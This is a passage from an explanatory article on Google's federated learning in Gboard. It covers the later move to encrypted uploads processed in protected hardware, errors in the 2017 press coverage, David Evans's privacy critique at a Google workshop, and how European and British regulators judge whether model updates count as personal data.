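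For most of Gboard's language models, the server added the noise after combining the updates. This protects users from anyone who examines the finished model, but not from Suliman and Leith's attack, which uses an update the server has not yet combined with others. Users also had to trust Google to add the noise.

### Encrypted uploads to Google's servers

By 2024, Google's researchers wanted outsiders to be able to check what its servers did. Daly and colleagues, including both writers of the 2017 post, wrote that year that calling a system federated learning "is not (and has never been) sufficient" to describe its privacy. They proposed using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that now hold some of Gboard's training data.

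Google first tried this hardware for finding new words. Sun and Sun reported experiments in April 2024. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced the technique the following March in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, reported that Gboard was using it for more than 900 languages. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that by October 2025 Google was also using such hardware to study how people used its generative AI features.

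Daly and colleagues announced on 2 October 2026 that Google had extended the approach to training, which works as follows:

1. The phone obtains an encryption key from a service running in protected hardware. It checks a public log for that service's software and for the list of programs allowed to use the data.
2. It encrypts its training examples and uploads them, tied to that list.
3. The service releases the decryption key only to an approved program, also running in protected hardware.
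4. The program trains the model and releases results with differential privacy.

Anyone can inspect the approved programs, including the part that adds the noise. Under the old system, people had to take Google's word for this step.

The new arrangement also improves the balance between privacy and accuracy, because the server has all the examples before training starts and can spread out each phone's contributions. In one English model trained for 5,000 rounds, each phone's data counted at most three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to reach a *ρ* of 0.232. The English model that held typing speed steady in the live test had a *ρ* of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use.

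In exchange, Google gave up immediate averaging for these models as well as the promise that data stays on the phone. The server now stores each person's contribution until training ends. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, but Daly and colleagues say the system enforces this only on a "best-effort" basis. Google can also see which uploads each round uses, though not what they contain.

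Much of the privacy now depends on the hardware. Researchers regularly find side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use, and Gascón and Raykova expect them to find more. Their system for collecting statistics therefore adds a new form of Secure Aggregation inside the protected hardware, so that individual data would stay hidden even if the hardware's protection failed. Gboard's training system decrypts the examples inside the hardware, so a successful attack there could expose what people typed. The old system could expose updates rather than the text itself, but Suliman and Leith showed that updates can reveal much of the same text.

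In wording that predates the October 2026 announcement, Google's help page for Gboard users says that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". That was true of the original method but does not fit a system in which phones upload encrypted typing data, even if Google cannot read it. Users can still opt out of both systems.

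## How press and researchers received it

### News coverage in April 2017

Technology sites covered the post within a week, and most only restated it. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017), a daily list of recommended reading, listed it first on 10 April and quoted its account of the training cycle. Android Authority's *Google testing new way to learn from your data while protecting privacy* (2017) said the method would be "a huge advance for user privacy" if other apps adopted it. An InfoWorld report, excerpted in APH Networks' *Android Gboard smartens up with federated machine learning*, included "ensured privacy" among the benefits and attributed the claim to Google's scientists.

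The business press was just as favourable. Jaikumar Vijayan's *Google Tests New Approach to Training Machine Learning Models* (2017) appeared in eWEEK on 12 April, and SiliconANGLE published the very similar *Google tests a collaborative approach to machine learning* (2017) a day later. Neither quoted anyone outside Google. Constellation Insights' *Google's New Approach for Machine Learning Focuses on User Privacy, Efficiency* (2017) did, but only its own firm's principal analyst, Doug Henschen. He liked the idea of "side-stepping privacy and security concerns" while avoiding the expense of moving and storing data. His one reservation was that training might take longer, which Google later found to be true of Gboard's next-word model.

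Two early reports confused federated learning with differential privacy, which Apple had announced for its own keyboard ten months earlier. VentureBeat used the term in its headline, as did Chance Miller's *Google testing new differential privacy strategy with Gboard for Android* for 9to5Google. Google's post does not mention differential privacy, and no Gboard model had a formal guarantee of it until 2022. VentureBeat added an explanation of the difference a day later. Engadget's *Gboard studies your behavior without sending details to Google* (2017) correctly explained that Apple added noise to the data it gathered, while Google left the data on the phone.

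Other details went wrong as well.

| Claim in the coverage | Where it appeared | What the post said |
|---|---|---|
| Google can read updates only once hundreds or thousands have arrived | VentureBeat, Vijayan, Constellation Insights, SiliconANGLE | Google was still building the production version of this protection |
| Federated learning trains models faster | Vijayan, SiliconANGLE | It offers "lower latency"; the post makes no claim about total training time |
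| Google already uses it for language models and image rankings | SiliconANGLE | Google hoped to do so |
| The Gboard test is about word suggestions | Engadget | The test was about suggested searches |
| The method is "still in the labs" | Constellation Insights | Google was testing it in Gboard |

The mistake about the threshold mattered most. Readers of these four reports would have thought that Google was technically unable to look at one person's update, when in April 2017 they had only Google's promise that it would not. The mistake was easy to make because McMahan and Ramage described the threshold in the present tense and didn't mention that the production version was unfinished until three sentences later.

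Vijayan and SiliconANGLE also misunderstood how the protection would work. They wrote that the servers wait for a large batch of updates, then decrypt them and add them together. A server that did this could read every update in the batch, which Secure Aggregation is designed to prevent.

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, was more critical because its reporter had also read the research paper. The reporter warned that someone might work backwards from what a model had learned to the data behind it. The reporter also relayed the researchers' suggestion that differential privacy could be the next step, and explained that combining the two methods would protect users from both the company and anyone examining the model. Google did roughly this with Gboard's language models years later. Motherboard's claim that federated learning "solves the problem of Google seeing your sensitive information"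 was too generous, however, because the server could still read individual updates in the Gboard test.

### An early technical reading

Murat Demirbas, a computer scientist who writes about distributed systems, wrote in *Paper summary* that the announcement "didn't make quite a splash" but was potentially transformative. He had expected something like it since January 2016, when he noticed how much a Google paper on TensorFlow emphasised support for different kinds of device, especially smartphones.

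Demirbas accepted the post's privacy claim but wrote, with a smiley, that "Google is winning twice, while you win only once." Users keep their data and get a better keyboard. Google gains insights without collecting the data, and Demirbas suspected that some of these might be useful for advertising. Google also gets free computation, since the phones do work that its servers would otherwise have to do. He expected the savings to be huge because there were more than 1.5 billion Android phones at the end of 2015.

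The point about insights has held up better than the one about computation. Google trained the query filter on clicks it had never been able to collect, so federated learning did give the company something new. Free computation seems to have mattered less. Google has since moved the training of some Gboard models back to its own servers, which it probably would not have done if saving on servers had been the main attraction.

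Demirbas was less impressed by the algorithm, which he called a small variation on standard training, since data centres already split the work between many machines and combine the results. He also noted that nothing in the algorithm specifically handles non-IID data. He thought it coped because gradient descent tolerates noise and because so many phones take part in each round. The paper's experiments partly support this. Adding phones did help on the digit task with non-IID data, but the saving in communication was still unusually small. He thought the authors had been careful not to overstate the algorithm's importance and had put more weight on identifying the problem and on their extensive tests.

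He also noticed that the paper doesn't give the length of a round. A round can only go as fast as its slowest phone, so Demirbas assumed that Google recruited extra phones, perhaps 5% or 10%, and estimated about five minutes per round. His estimate was too long for Gboard's next-word model, whose rounds averaged about two minutes.

### From announcement to standard reference

The 2019 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues on Google's production system for federated learning cites the post for a general description of the technique. Adrian Colyer summarised that paper on his blog in June 2019, recommending the post as a "good high-level overview" and repeating the post's claims about privacy.

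McMahan and Ramage had hoped for a wide conversation among specialists, and in March 2019 Google released software that outsiders could use to take part. TensorFlow (2019) announced TensorFlow Federated, a free toolkit that let researchers try federated learning on their own models and add new algorithms. People could run the tutorials in a web browser. The developers wanted to add differential privacy, Secure Aggregation and versions for the major device platforms "over time".

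The coverage again described more than the product could yet do. A CNET report, discussed on Slashdot under the headline *Google Tool Lets Any AI App Learn Without Taking All Your Data*, explained that the software learns on the phone and sends only what it has learned back to the app's maker. Khari Johnson of VentureBeat wrote that developers would be able to train models across many mobile devices. He called health care a promising field, citing Owkin, whose machine-learning platform is used by hospitals and drug companies, and expected firms such as Facebook to adopt similar techniques. He also mentioned difficulties that most of the 2017 reports had omitted, including possible bias from training only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi.

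Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, brought federated learning to a much larger audience in 2019 with a New York Times essay, *Privacy Should Not Be a Luxury Good*. He presented the method as evidence that products do not always need more data to become more helpful, and wrote that it lets Google's products improve "without collecting raw data from your device". This sounds as if it describes the whole company, but the uses Google had written up in research papers by then were mainly features of its keyboard, and Google had made clear in the 2017 post that the method did nothing for data already in the cloud.

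In *Google Federated Privacy 2019*, David Evans (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, noted that the passage came right before Pichai turned to government regulation of privacy. He called Pichai's essay "a masterpiece in obfuscation and misdirection".

### Evans's objection at Google's workshop

Evans had raised his doubts with Google's researchers at a workshop on federated learning that McMahan and Peter Kairouz organised at the company's Seattle offices. About 40 Google staff and 40 academics attended in person, and others watched online. Evans used the last few minutes of a technical talk to ask what purpose the Google researchers' privacy work served for the company.

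Evans's argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of "privacy." Privacy with a small "p" is the protection of a company's data from outsiders, once called confidentiality. Privacy with a capital "P" is a human right and a social value, which constant surveillance damages however well the company guards what it collects. Evans borrowed a comparison from the writer Maciej Cegłowski, who likened technology giants to dragons that can truthfully boast of protecting their gold, when the problem is their appetite for more.

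Somebody who cares only about confidentiality can work on privacy at Google without difficulty. Evans told those who cared about the larger kind to assume, given the nature of Google's business, that the company's purpose was probably to harm it, and to be self-critical in any argument to the contrary. He described two ways in which good technical work could do harm:

- A company can use privacy technology to justify collecting more data. Evans considered this harmful even if the technology works perfectly and nobody can infer anything sensitive about an individual.
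- A company can use its research to delay or confuse regulators, and as publicity that misleads the public.

Evans then compared Google's researchers with scientists at tobacco and fossil fuel companies, while conceding that it was "grossly unfair" to group Google itself with those companies. Some of those scientists had produced findings that were bad for business, which their employers suppressed or distorted while advertising their investment in science. So he challenged Google's researchers to do work whose results the company might want to suppress, such as measuring how much privacy people lose through its products and how that changes their behaviour. They had the data and the skills, and could run experiments on a scale nobody outside Google could match.

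Evans had been nervous about the talk, but the Google staff took it well and were willing to think about how the company looked from outside. They replied that where Google keeps data matters a lot inside a large organisation, even if it makes little difference to a cryptographer because a company that supplies the phone's operating system could get at everything anyway. Data on a phone, data in a company database and encrypted data with noise added are exposed to different numbers of employees and programs, and much of Google's privacy work aimed to reduce that exposure. Evans agreed that this made sense, "at least for small p privacy".

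Evans also learned that an internal board, required by an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, reviews the privacy of every Google product and can ask for changes. Staff were vague about whether it could stop a launch. Evans approved of the board but saw an obvious weakness, which was that its members work for Google. He compared them to team doctors who decide whether an injured football player has a concussion. Overall, he left encouraged.

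The reply about internal access is good and fits the internal controls Google later described, but it does not address the worry about appetite for data. Google now collects encrypted uploads for some Gboard models and justifies this by pointing to better privacy technology, which is close to what Evans warned about. In Google's favour, outsiders can inspect the programs that use those uploads.

### Whether regulators treat updates as personal data

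In Europe, a company needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to process an update that counts as personal data, but the regulation does not apply if the update is anonymous. Android Authority reported in 2017 that Google anonymises each phone's update by mixing it with other people's. Regulators have since advised against assuming that updates are anonymous.

*TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) gives the clearest statement on whether the updates sent by devices are personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, produced it with Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. The report says the answer depends on the system. Whoever is responsible for the data must ask whether information about a person could be extracted from what the devices send, and must not assume that updates or finished models are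 anonymous. The report describes reconstruction as difficult and, in most cases, perhaps impossible, so it does not treat every update as personal data. It also says that training on the phone is itself processing, so keeping the data there does not exempt a company from the law. The EDPS adds that the report is not a statement of its policy.

The Spanish agency AEPD welcomed federated learning in *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025), partly because organisations could train models on data they would never otherwise share. Evans had worried about much the same effect.

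The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has since set out a two-part test for such cases in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a version adopted in July 2026 for public consultation. Data is personal if it relates to somebody and that person is identifiable by means that are reasonably likely to be used. The same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

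Under this test, an individual update in the original Gboard system would probably be personal data in Google's hands. Suliman and Leith recovered typed words from simulated updates, and Google's server receives the internet address each update comes from, which the EDPB gives as an example of an identifier. Google's lack of interest in reading updates would do little to change this, because the EDPB warns against relying on "lack of motivation". Effective technical restrictions on access count for more.

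Secure Aggregation strengthens the argument that the data is anonymous but does not prove it. The EDPB notes that combined data can still relate to individuals if some technique can extract information about them, as with Google's table of unknown words.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar view in guidance that is under review after a change in the law. It lists federated learning's advantages, such as having no central store of data for an attacker to steal, but warns that updates may indirectly expose private information, especially to anyone who can see a single device's update. It advises organisations to combine the method with other protections, including Secure Aggregation and differential privacy.
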